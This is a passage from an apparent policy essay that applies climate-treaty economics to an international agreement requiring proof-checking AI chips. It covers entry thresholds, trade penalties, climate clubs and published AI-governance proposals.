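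Thresholds worked well where everyone's contribution counted. Groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, all six players joined 95 percent of the time. Some agreement formed in 85 percent of rounds, and groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum. McEvoy and his co-authors compare these earnings with the 60.5, 57.9 and 22 percent that players earned in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no thresholds.

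When three members were enough, agreements formed in only 47.5 percent of rounds. The most profitable agreement, with exactly three members, formed in 23.3 percent. Groups chose a threshold of three 59 times and failed to meet it 31 times. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold. In the simplest version, a player who blocked an agreement gave up 3.5 and reduced each outsider's payoff by 13.5.

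McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of earning less than others. Someone who feels it strongly enough may vote for a threshold of three because they would be glad to see three other people form an agreement, but will refuse to join it themselves. This dislike could also explain why all six players joined in 18.3 percent of these rounds, although the last three contributions added no benefit. Members earned 13.5 whether three or six players joined, but when all six joined, nobody earned more than anyone else.

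Each of these rates comes from only six groups, and the players could not waive a threshold they had chosen. The results are good evidence that people join when they are pivotal and nobody can free-ride. They also suggest that a threshold of six among ten states, where members get 22 and outsiders get 39.5, could provoke refusals even though a state would be better off joining.

In *Not It*, McEvoy tested almost that case, with groups of ten and a threshold that he set. Agreements formed in 96.2 percent of trials when they needed three members and in 61.5 percent when they needed six. With the higher threshold, members of an agreement that formed earned about 11 each and outsiders 26, compared with 8 if the agreement failed.

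At least half of the players who decided first, second, third or fourth refused to join, as we would expect if players were racing to stay outside. With the threshold of three, most of the early deciders joined. McEvoy points out that he raised the threshold by raising the cost of contributing, which also made free-riding more attractive, so he cannot tell which change discouraged people from joining.

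None of these players could revise a threshold, but some in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) could. In that experiment, 196 students played ten rounds in groups of four. If all four joined, each earned 32. If three joined, each member earned 24 and the outsider earned up to 44. If no one contributed, everyone kept 20. Some groups needed all four members and others needed at least three. The rest tried for four and, if that failed, voted again with a threshold of three.

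| Rule | All four joined | Three joined | Any agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four required | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| At least three required | 9% | 35% | 44% |
| Four, then three if that fails | 35% | 18% | 53% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, so the lower threshold didn't produce more agreements, only smaller ones. The share of full agreements fell from 57 to 35 percent when a second attempt was allowed, as sceptics of thresholds would predict, but the statistical evidence for that drop is weak. Average contributions under the two rules were close, at 13.6 and 12.4 out of 20.

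Groups that had just failed to get four members were less likely to agree on three than groups that had needed only three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the others learned from the failure that someone meant to free-ride, and that some then refused to let that person benefit from their contributions. So people sometimes let an agreement collapse even when continuing would leave them better off. But the nine states in the example would be giving up a proportionally much larger gain, from 9.5 to 41.5, than the students, who gave up a gain from 20 to 24.

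The experimenters disagree about how much people mind free-riders. Gerber and her co-authors point out that a fair number of their groups accepted one, which they take as evidence against a widespread aversion to inequality. Governments may behave differently from the players in either experiment, since they have to defend a treaty's terms to voters and to the firms that would bear its costs.

### Counting states, counting chips, or naming names

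The ten states in the example are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them sign, but it would matter a great deal in a hardware mandate.

With the European Union in mind, Harstad models a club whose members gain different amounts from a joint project. He finds that the minimum number of participants should be higher when each one's participation benefits the others more, and lower when members differ more. He also allows for a second threshold, above which the project becomes compulsory for everyone. The European Union can impose something like that on its members, but a worldwide treaty cannot. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, also study unequal countries and conclude that requiring full participation would be efficient.

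*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of climate delegates, found that small countries with little bargaining power tend to prefer large membership requirements. That makes sense if a small state's signature matters only when the treaty needs nearly every state to sign.

An entry threshold based only on the number of ratifications gives every signature the same weight. If a hardware mandate took effect after 40 ratifications, 40 countries without a chip factory or a large data centre could bring it into force and change almost nothing, and no chipmaking state's ratification would be needed. A simple count fits better if the danger could come from any country with a few ordinary machines, because each new member then closes a gap in coverage.

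A threshold can instead require a share of whatever the treaty regulates. McEvoy and colleagues note that the Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol also combined a count with a share. Under such a rule, a single state can block the treaty if the other states' combined share falls short of the threshold.

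Suppose one state makes 40 percent of the covered chips, another makes 30 percent, and three others make 10 percent each. If the agreement takes effect once states making 55 percent of the chips have joined, no single state can block it, because the other four make at least 60 percent. At a threshold of 75 percent, either of the two large producers can block it, and at 95 percent any of the five can. The states that can block the agreement are the only ones that cannot free-ride on it, because it cannot take effect without them.

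For chips, negotiators could set the threshold as a share of production or of computing power. Production is easier to count because so few factories make advanced chips. A high production threshold would make hardly any countries pivotal besides Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. But Taiwan could not simply ratify a treaty as a state, because most governments do not recognise it as one.

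Shares of computing power would be a closer measure of the danger, because the chips already in data centres will keep running unchecked programs whatever the factories make next. But they are harder to establish. Governments would have to agree whether a chip counts for the country where it sits or the country whose company owns it, and some would have reasons to hide what they have. The Montreal negotiators fixed 1986 as their base year, but computing power is growing so fast that a state with a negligible share in the base year could have one of the largest by the time the mandate took effect, and the threshold would not reflect that growth.

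The most direct method is to list the states whose ratification the treaty needs, as the nuclear test ban treaty does with 44. Each listed state then knows that the treaty cannot take effect without it, whatever the others do, and that it can demand payment for joining. In the ten-state example, if the nine would never waive this requirement, the tenth state cannot free-ride, but the others gain 40.5 each from its signature and could pay it up to 364.5 in total. If they would waive it, the tenth state needs at least 31.5 to make joining worthwhile, and the others would pay no more than 76.5. A deal is possible in both cases, but a firm requirement lets a state bargaining for better terms demand much more, and every state on the list can make the same demand.

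Each state added to the list of required ratifiers can block the treaty, and listing it strengthens the treaty only if the others would really stop without it. If one of the few makers of advanced chips refused to join, the others might well decide that a mandate was pointless, so their threat to abandon it would be believable. They would almost certainly go ahead without a country that only buys chips, so listing that country would invite it to refuse in the expectation that they would not carry out the threat.

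## Trade penalties and members-only benefits

Many economists think that a country whose participation the others do not need will join only if members penalize it for staying out or offer it a benefit that outsiders cannot get. An agreement that does either is called a club.

In the earlier models, members could respond to a free-rider only by relaxing their own rules, which hurt them too. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this an internal penalty because it uses only the moves of the original game. An external penalty comes from some other relationship between the countries, such as trade. In his example, members of a whaling treaty tax imports from a country that won't cooperate, so they can punish that country and still protect whales.

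### How large a penalty must be

Suppose the ten states fix every member's strictness at a target, *t*, which stays the same however many join. An outsider keeps its strictness at 1. A state that joins adds *t* − 1 units of strictness, each worth 1 to it, and its cost rises from 1/2 to *t*²/2. On balance it loses

(*t*² − 1)/2 − (*t* − 1) = (*t* − 1)²/2.

A penalty at least this large makes joining worthwhile.

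| Target strictness | Penalty needed | Payoff to each state if all ten join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 37.5 |
| 7 | 18 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 50 |

A penalty of 8 is a fifth of what full cooperation would need, but it secures more than two-thirds of the gain. If all ten states join, none of them incurs it. Securing the last part of the gain by raising the target from 7 to 10 more than doubles the penalty and adds only 4.5 to each state's payoff.

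### The climate club

In the club Nordhaus proposes, each member makes its polluters pay at least a target price for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. It can do this through a tax, tradable permits or both. Members also put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members.

A single target carbon price gives governments one number to negotiate. If they divided up the gains directly, a majority could always propose a new division that gave its members more. Three countries might agree to take 100 each, and then two of them could vote for 110, 110 and 80. Nordhaus calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome", and his proposal rules out payments between countries in order to avoid it.

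His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, China, the European Union and tropical Africa. It covers one period and uses data from 2011. Each region wants the highest national income after climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs. The program starts from some set of members and picks a random group of regions. If every region in the group would gain by switching sides, they all switch. The program repeats this until it finds no group that would gain by switching.

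In one example in the paper, every high-income country except the United States is already a member, the target is $25 a ton, and the tariff is 4 percent. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from less climate damage | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without tariffs | −1.2 | 7.0 |
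| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with tariffs | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without tariffs, the United States is $8.2 billion better off staying out, but with them it is $44.1 billion better off joining. Most of that difference comes from the tariffs it would charge the countries still outside, and this income disappears as they join. The last members stay in because of the cost of leaving. If every other region were inside and the tariff were only 2 percent, the tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it left, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

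Nordhaus tested four target carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. He set the target price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, so he also assumed more damage per ton when he tested a higher price. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

| Target price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Everyone joins at low tariffs |
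| $25 | 18% | Six regions stay out at a 1% tariff; everyone is in by 3% |
| $50 | 36% | About three members at 2%; only two regions stay out at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four members at 9%; some regions stay out even at 10% |

The averages of about three and about four members come from cases where the model found no stable club and membership kept changing.

The club fails at a target price of $100 because a higher target raises the cost of joining much more than the penalty for staying out. Acting alone, a large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would charge its polluters a tenth of the target price. To join, it must raise its price from $2.50 to $25 if the target is $25, and from $10 to $100 if the target is $100. If costs rise with the square of the emissions cut, as in the simplified version of the model, joining costs sixteen times as much at $100 as at $25,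 but a given tariff hurts the country no more. Most regions would rather pay the tariff, which does little harm when few members charge it. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with the $100 target than with the $50 target.

Regions whose economies emit a lot of carbon were the hardest to attract. South Africa joined in 45 percent of the combinations that had a tariff and India in 53 percent, compared with 83 percent for the European Union. States with a large uncertified industry and little foreign trade would probably be similarly hard to attract to a hardware mandate.

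Like the model that stops at three members, this one assumes that each ton of emissions does the same damage. Nordhaus acknowledges that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems, because any of several groups of regions could keep emissions below it.

An efficient climate policy raises the carbon price over time, and a one-period model cannot show whether a club would survive the increase. In *Dynamic climate clubs*, Nordhaus (2021) extended the analysis to many periods and added technological change. He concluded that tariffs alone would not support deep emissions cuts and that cheaper clean technology alone would not stop free-riding, but that the two together could meet international climate goals.

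In the ten-state example, with a target strictness of 5, halving the cost of proof checks reduces the necessary penalty from 8 to 2.25. Cheaper proofs could shrink an agreement in Barrett's model with a fixed mandate, but they make a club with a fixed target easier to hold together.

### Taxing every import or only some

Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus objects that this is complicated and misses most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on carbon content would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Other countries suffer from all of an outsider's emissions, not only those from making exports, so he proposes taxing all its exports at one rate. The penalty would also be roughly proportionate to the damage. By staying out of a $25 club, the United States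 would do about $16 billion of damage a year to other countries, and a 2 percent tariff would cost it $10 billion.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, used a detailed model of world trade to test carbon border taxes. In the model, even the best-designed taxes reduced global emissions by only 1.3 percent beyond what countries' own carbon taxes achieved, which is 3.4 percent of the additional cut that full cooperation would deliver. Since the border taxes depend on the average emissions of a national industry, no single firm can lower its tax by cutting its own emissions. Industries that trade little produce more than 80 percent of the emissions from production, and the border taxes hardly affect them. The border taxes also lower fuel prices by reducing demand, so countries without a carbon tax burn more fuel.

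A tariff on outsiders' goods is a much stronger penalty than a duty on the goods' carbon content. Bourany (2024), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, finds that the best climate club has a carbon tax of $110 a ton and a 50 percent tariff on outsiders' goods. To replace that tariff with a duty on carbon content, members would have to charge $1,250 for each ton emitted in making their imports, more than eleven times what their own firms pay.

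A narrow penalty can still work if it falls on something the outsider depends on. Some countries, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, stay out of Bourany's club however high the tariff on their goods. They would lose a lot from a carbon tax, and goods tariffs can take away only their limited gains from trade in goods. Tariffs on their oil and gas hurt them much more, and every country joins when members impose them.

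A duty on imported chips without proof checks would resemble a duty on carbon content. It would discourage foreign firms from selling such chips to members, but it would not penalize a state that makes unchecked chips and uses them at home, perhaps for its army. A tariff on all of that state's exports would penalize it, and so might a penalty on a particular import or export that is essential to its chip industry.

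### A ban on trade, and why it needs a threshold

In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, Barrett (1997) found that a credible threat by members to cut off trade with outsiders may be enough to sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty also has an entry threshold. Once every state has joined, there are no outsiders, so members never have to restrict trade.

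The ten states can illustrate the logic, although his model is more elaborate. Suppose the target strictness is 4, so a state loses 4.5 by joining, and that trade between any two states is worth 1 to each, but members trade only with one another. If seven of the other nine states are members, a state has seven trading partners if it joins and two if it stays out. The trade gain of 5 exceeds the loss of 4.5, so it joins. If only six others are members, joining gives it six partners instead of three, a gain of only 3, so it stays out. A state that joined alone would lose all nine of its partners.

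Membership is stable at either zero or all ten states. An entry threshold of eight moves the states from zero to ten because no state cuts off any trade until eight have ratified. By then, each of the eight would lose by leaving, and the other two would lose by staying out.

This threshold is more believable than the ones without trade penalties, where nine states had a strong incentive to waive a requirement for ten. With the penalties, seven states would gain nothing by waiving a requirement for eight and keeping the same target, because each of them would then want to leave.

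The usual example of successful trade penalties is the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Many countries had their own reasons to give up the chemicals, so it is hard to know how much the ban contributed to the treaty's success.

The weak point of a trade ban is that members may not carry out the threat. Suppose nine of the ten states have joined and the last one refuses. Each of the nine loses 1 by ending its trade with the holdout. If the ban persuades the holdout to join, each gains 3 from the holdout's extra strictness, but if the holdout never gives in, the nine bear the loss without any gain. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

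In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries with different fuel demand and climate damage. For some parameter values, the threat of an embargo stabilized a global agreement that would otherwise have failed. For others, the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

### Tariffs that pay the countries that charge them

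The threat of a tariff can be more credible than the threat of a ban, because the country that charges the tariff may profit. When a large economy taxes imports, foreign sellers often cut their prices to keep its customers, and so pay part of the tax. In the 2015 climate club model, small tariffs therefore raise the importing region's income, which gives members a reason to carry out the threat.

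That profit also gives members a reason to keep some countries out. A government that earns money from tariffs on a rival while sheltering its own firms may not want the rival to join. In a hardware mandate, the states that make advanced chips would probably have the most influence over the technical standard. They could write it so that only their own firms' designs passed, then charge everyone else for failing to comply.

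The profit also depends on outsiders not retaliating with their own tariffs. Nordhaus assumes they don't, and proposes that trade law forbid it. If they do, the few members of a small club face tariffs from most of the world. The first states to join a trade ban would be in a similar position.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour allow for retaliation in their version of the club. A few founding members adopt a carbon price and set the tariffs on outsiders that most benefit the founders, and outsiders retaliate with the tariffs that most benefit themselves. Other countries then decide whether to join. The table gives the highest carbon price at which every country is a member.

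| Founding members | Highest price that everyone accepts, per ton | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

For comparison, the ideal worldwide price in the model is $156, which would cut emissions by 41 percent. With the European Union and the United States as founders, countries that trade heavily with them, such as Canada and Turkey, join first. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. Australia and India join last, and in the end no country pays a penalty. A club can therefore survive retaliation, at least when its founders include the largest markets and choose a price low enough for every country to join.

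In Bourany's model, retaliation gives members another reason to leave a club with a high carbon tax and moderate tariffs. But a club that is already large enough can bring in every country by threatening to escalate a trade war.

In agent-based simulations, which follow each state's choices in turn, the United States or the European Union could sometimes start a lasting club alone if members traded with one another on better terms, but China could not. In other trade models, clubs are fragile when members' factories rely on parts from outside the club, because the club's tariffs raise the members' own costs. Chipmakers buy materials and equipment from many countries, so a club built around chips could easily have this problem.

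Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, suggests asking less of outsiders to avoid a trade war. In his design, the founders, the United States and the European Union, set their own carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed share of it or face tariffs. The founders set that share as high as they can without provoking retaliation, which works out at 43 percent. They also have a stronger reason to set a high price, because each increase in it raises everyone else's.

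In his model, this achieves 32 percent of the ideal worldwide cut in emissions. An ordinary club of the same two members that attracted nobody else would achieve 9 percent, and countries acting separately 7 percent. If the founders could not make each other cooperate, perhaps because one was too powerful to punish, the tiered club would achieve 16 percent. A tiered hardware mandate might require members to check programs against demanding rules and other states to apply only a simple one, such as the rule about credentials.

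### Whether trade law allows it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally give one another the same tariff treatment, and a uniform penalty on some of them would break that rule. Nordhaus thinks it would be a mistake to try to fit his tariff into the existing exceptions. He would rather amend trade law to openly permit the tariff for climate purposes and prohibit retaliation. But the WTO normally decides by consensus, so the countries that expected to pay the penalty could block the amendment. He also warns of serious danger to the trading system, and says he offers the club as an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal.

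*A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (Tarr, 2026) tries to design a club that current WTO rules would allow. Members would commit to net-zero emissions by 2050, with targets every five years. They would put high, rising tariffs on carbon-intensive imports from non-members and tax their own exports of those goods to non-members. The club would also add a uniform tariff surcharge, much like the one in the 2015 proposal. The surcharge looks like the part most vulnerable to a legal challenge.

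A hardware mandate might have a better case because the main trade treaty lets governments protect their essential security interests and specifically mentions nuclear materials and trade in arms. A state could argue that chips able to run dangerous AI belong in the same category, though tariffs on unrelated goods such as shoes and furniture would be harder to defend on those grounds.

Penalties also look like bullying by rich countries. Iverson takes that objection seriously, but answers that any effective climate agreement needs some coercion and that the most powerful economies are best placed to apply it. In the 2015 results, every region was better off with tariffs and a modest carbon price than with no club. This included the regions that stayed outside and paid the tariffs, because they gained more from other countries' emissions cuts than they lost in trade. A similar defence of a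 hardware mandate would require outsiders to agree that unchecked AI was dangerous to them.

### Benefits that members can withhold

Members can also create a benefit and keep it to themselves, rather than penalize outsiders. Safety can't be that benefit, because outsiders enjoy it anyway. *Political enablers of ambitious climate policies* lists better access to members' markets, money for the transition to clean energy, and shared technology as possible benefits. In the club that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour model, members abolish all tariffs on one another's goods, so a country that joins gains free trade with them as well as avoiding the penalties.

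A penalty and a benefit of the same size give a state the same incentive to join. In the ten-state example with a target strictness of 5, a penalty of 8 for staying out and a payment of 8 for joining would each offset what a state loses by joining. But they cost members different amounts. Once all ten states have joined, the penalty costs nothing, while the payments total 80 a round, which members can only collect from themselves. If only one state has joined, the payment costs 8, but a penalty from a single state may be too weak to influence the others.

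Payments therefore suit the early stage of an agreement, and penalties suit the later stage. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* reaches a similar result with a model in which the best policy is to reward cooperation while it is rare and switch to punishment once cooperation reaches a certain level. The paper adds that this policy is probably unrealistic for climate agreements, because it is so difficult for states to punish each other.

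Benefits can also give members a reason to stay. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a refund scheme meant to make countries join, comply and remain members. A state that left would give up its future refunds.

Members may not want to withhold benefits that cost almost nothing to share once they exist, such as software that finds proofs or a tested design for a checker. Barrett has pointed out that several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, require members to cooperate on research but don't encourage them to keep the results from outsiders. He thinks this is probably because withholding the results would hurt the members themselves. Similarly, if an outsider would use free proof-checking software, members are safer when it has the software. Withholding it to make membership more attractive would mean more unchecked computing in the meantime.

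Withholding advanced chips avoids that conflict, because an outsider with fewer chips can also run fewer unchecked programs. Several proposals for AI agreements would restrict outsiders' access to chips in this way.

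## Using chips and market access to draw states into an AI agreement

Only a few countries make advanced AI chips, so together they could refuse to sell to everyone else. Several proposals for agreements to regulate or halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) rely on that power, and one would also bar non-members' goods from members' markets. None of them makes proof-checking hardware a condition of membership, but an agreement requiring it would need to attract the same states with much the same incentives.

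*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition that would start with the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

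*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows an export rule from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties to the treaty may not export nuclear material to states that fall short of the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement would apply the same rule to large quantities of the newest AI chips, with a new International AI Agency judging compliance.

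Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, ask for much more in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a halt that could last decades. Their draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

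| Proposal | Who joins | What members get | What outsiders lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any state that earns a certificate | Access to members' markets, safe AI technology, help with monitoring firms | Sales of AI and of goods made with it; perhaps chips | A new organisation certifies; each state enforces through its own laws |
| O'Keefe | The US and its democratic allies, then most states that accept the terms | Chips, software and a share of AI's benefits | Chips, and possibly cloud computing and high-risk models | Members negotiate standards and apply them at home |
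| Belfield | Chip-producing allies, then states that pass the agency's checks | Large quantities of the newest chips | Those chips | The agency judges compliance; exporters act on its findings |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, then ideally everyone | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Chips and chipmaking equipment; perhaps trade and visas | The US and China, each with a veto |

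### Who gets a say

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement. Training runs above 10²² calculations but below the banned size would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Other parties could attend the Council's sessions when invited.

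They expect that a coalition that includes both countries could attract nearly every other state. But a state with its own chip industry would be accepting rules that two rivals wrote. The draft allows the Council to expand, so the Netherlands or South Korea would have good reason to hold out for a seat.

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it could still take part through a separate arrangement. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories. Taiwan would then have made a real commitment, but not a ratification, so negotiators could not count it toward an ordinary entry-into-force threshold.

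Trager and colleagues would spread control more widely. The IAEA reserves board seats for whichever countries currently have the most advanced nuclear technology, and an AI organisation could do the same while keeping places for others. Trager and colleagues would have each government inspect its own AI firms, because international inspectors might carry trade secrets to rivals. O'Keefe also relies on national regulators, because he doubts that states would trust an international body with their AI industries. Experts from the central organisation and other members would check each government's work, and the organisation could expel a state that failed.

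### Shutting uncertified countries out of the market

The import ban copies a system that already works in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground planes. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. Any government that wants its airlines to fly to those markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

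The weak point of such a system is that a government may prefer to keep trading with an offender, so Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should lose its own certificate if its laws do not enforce the ban.

The trade-ban example from the previous section shows why this helps. A state with the target strictness of 4 bears a net cost of 4.5, and trade with each partner is worth 1. Suppose nine of the ten states have joined. A member loses 1 by cutting off trade with the tenth, so it might quietly keep trading. If it loses its certificate for doing so, it gives up trade worth 8 to keep trade worth 1. It ends up worse off even if it also drops its proof checks and saves the 4.5. Members can still escape the duty to enforce, but only by agreeing to change the rule together.

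The same rule makes the departure of a large member more dangerous, and Trager and colleagues warn of a cascade. Suppose all ten states have joined, and one whose market is worth four ordinary partners leaves after a change of government. Each of the nine remaining members now gets 8 from trade if it stays and 4 if it follows the large state out. Staying brings only 4 more, which is less than the 4.5 that membership costs, so they leave too. In AI, the United States and China are each large enough to set off such a cascade.

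Similar systems have an encouraging record, but it is hard to interpret. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They also cite a finding by Steven Hoffman and colleagues that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But negotiators may attach trade rules mainly to treaties that governments already want, which would produce the same pattern.

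Aviation is also an easy case because a country's airlines must land at foreign airports to do international business, and the major powers all want planes to be safe. Trager and colleagues concede that the major powers' interests in AI diverge more. Their proposal covers only civilian AI, so a state that ran unchecked programs for its army and sold nothing made with them would lose little from the import ban.

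### Chips that members can take back

Chips and market access both reward members, but a state can keep chips after it leaves. O'Keefe lists benefits that members could share with poorer states, including cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity, and cash. He warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state join, collect computing hardware or the files that make up a model, and then leave with them.

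Suppose that a steady supply of members' chips is worth 16 a round to a state, and that the agreement sets a strictness of 5, so leaving saves it 8 a round. A state that leaves keeps its old chips, but they lose a quarter of their value each round. Compared with staying, it loses 4 in chip value in the first round, 7 in the second and 9.25 in the third, so it is ahead in the first two rounds and behind in each later one. In total, leaving is still slightly better over four rounds but clearly worse over five, so a government focused on the next election might leave.

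Belfield thinks chips make good leverage because the penalty for losing access to them grows over time. New generations arrive so quickly that a stockpile goes out of date within months or years, so a state that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying.

Members could also make the loss immediate. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop unless an outside party regularly renewed their certificates, as in the flexHEG design. A state that left the agreement would then lose the full 16 at once to save 8, and smuggled chips would stop working too.

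Scher and colleagues get part of the same effect without new chips. Their draft gives parties 120 days to move every sizeable group of AI chips into declared facilities, where other parties can watch them and more easily disable them if a party keeps breaking the rules. Each sale or transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval from the technical body. They admit that a government could defect quickly because the chips would still exist. If members scrapped the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but members would also give up the AI services they already use.

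Buyers may dislike chips that a foreign government can switch off. The British think tank Chatham House, in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control, because American policy has become unpredictable. A cautious government will value the chips less the more easily members can take them back. Shared control of the certificates would help, since no single member could switch off another's chips.

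### Making proof checks the condition of membership

To turn any of these proposals into a hardware mandate, negotiators would have to decide which devices it covers. The existing thresholds are meant for training, which takes thousands of chips. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the banned amount of training.

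A proof mandate also covers running a program, and running a trained model takes far less computing than training it. A cluster too small to train a dangerous model might still run a stolen one. Negotiators would therefore have to set the cluster-size threshold much lower, or require the checks in every chip of a given type regardless of cluster size.

Extending the mandate to weaker devices would cover more of the danger, but the mandate would then rely on goods that outsiders could buy elsewhere. According to Belfield, the newest AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips, and very few firms can make them. Many more firms can make ordinary chips.

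The condition also has to start before the hardware exists, because even chips with built-in monitoring are years away. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add such monitoring to existing chips one or two years after developing it, if governments already knew where those chips were. Proof checkers would probably take longer than monitors, because they have to block programs and not just report on them.

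Under Belfield's agreement, members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry, then audit the companies that handle it, then require security features on the chip, and only then withhold chips from states outside the agreement. This order seems workable for a proof-checking mandate, which could begin with the registry and software checks at the entrance to each data centre, and set a date after which members could buy only proof-checking chips.

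Once proof-checking chips were on sale, members could offer them to outsiders instead of refusing to sell. O'Keefe mentions, as a more speculative idea, that mechanisms on exported chips might stop buyers from using them for certain risky purposes. A state that bought proof-checking chips would follow the rule without joining, but it could not vote on changes to the rule, which would give it a reason to join. It would also have less reason to build its own chip industry than a state that could buy no chips at all. But members would give up part of their penalty for staying out, and a state content to follow the rule without a vote would never have to enforce it against anyone else.

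#### Who certifies

Anyone with a correct checker can confirm a proof, so proofs need no certifier, but people would still have to approve the rule, the checking program and the chip. States would have to negotiate the rule. Experts from any country could examine the checking program if its developers published it. The chip is harder to approve because its maker could leave a way around the checker, so inspectors would need access to the few factories that produce it. The organisation Trager and colleagues propose could then certify whether a country's law requires the approved chips and whether its regulator can enforce that law.

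This division would ease their worry about secrets, at least for simple rules, because a chip can refuse a program without showing it to a foreign inspector. They also point out that a state might recommend a standard while refusing to explain the research behind it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. If the standard were a formal rule, the other states could at least see exactly what it forbids, even if they didn't know why.

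Changing the rules quickly would be harder. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training in an emergency, for up to 30 days before the Council has to approve. If an official tightened a rule that millions of chips enforce, every program whose proof did not cover the new rule would stop. Members would need a grace period, which attackers could exploit.

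#### Recognising goods made with uncertified AI

Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a car or a medicine whether an unchecked AI system helped to design it. The timber trade has a similar problem, because wood from a well-managed forest looks like any other wood. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets forestry standards, therefore has separate organisations certify every firm that handles the wood. Trager and colleagues suggest this method, known as chain of custody, for products that buyers cannot tell apart, and note that engineers can already mark digital files to show where they came from.

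Proof-checking hardware could make the records more reliable. A chip could attach a signed statement to each design or piece of software it produced, confirming that the program had passed its check. Members would treat a product without such a record as uncertified.

Firms could still cheat. A drug company might find a new molecule with unchecked AI, then give a certified system a hint strong enough that it arrives at the same molecule and signs for it. Such laundering could take little effort, because a good answer is often much easier to confirm than to find.

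A ban by country avoids the problem, because a customs officer only needs to know where the work was done. But it may be harder to defend in law. Trager and colleagues think the trade restrictions they propose could satisfy World Trade Organization rules if the restrictions passed the WTO's "necessity test". Judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Signed records from individual firms could be that alternative. If a company in an uncertified country can show that it uses proof-checking chips, a total ban on its products looks excessive.

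If the import ban exempted firms that use checked chips in states outside the agreement, their governments would have less reason to join. Exporters could use checked chips for foreign orders while the rest of the country ran unchecked programs, and the state would keep its export markets. The ban would then have the same weakness as a tax on the carbon content of imports, which has little effect on what a country makes for its own use.

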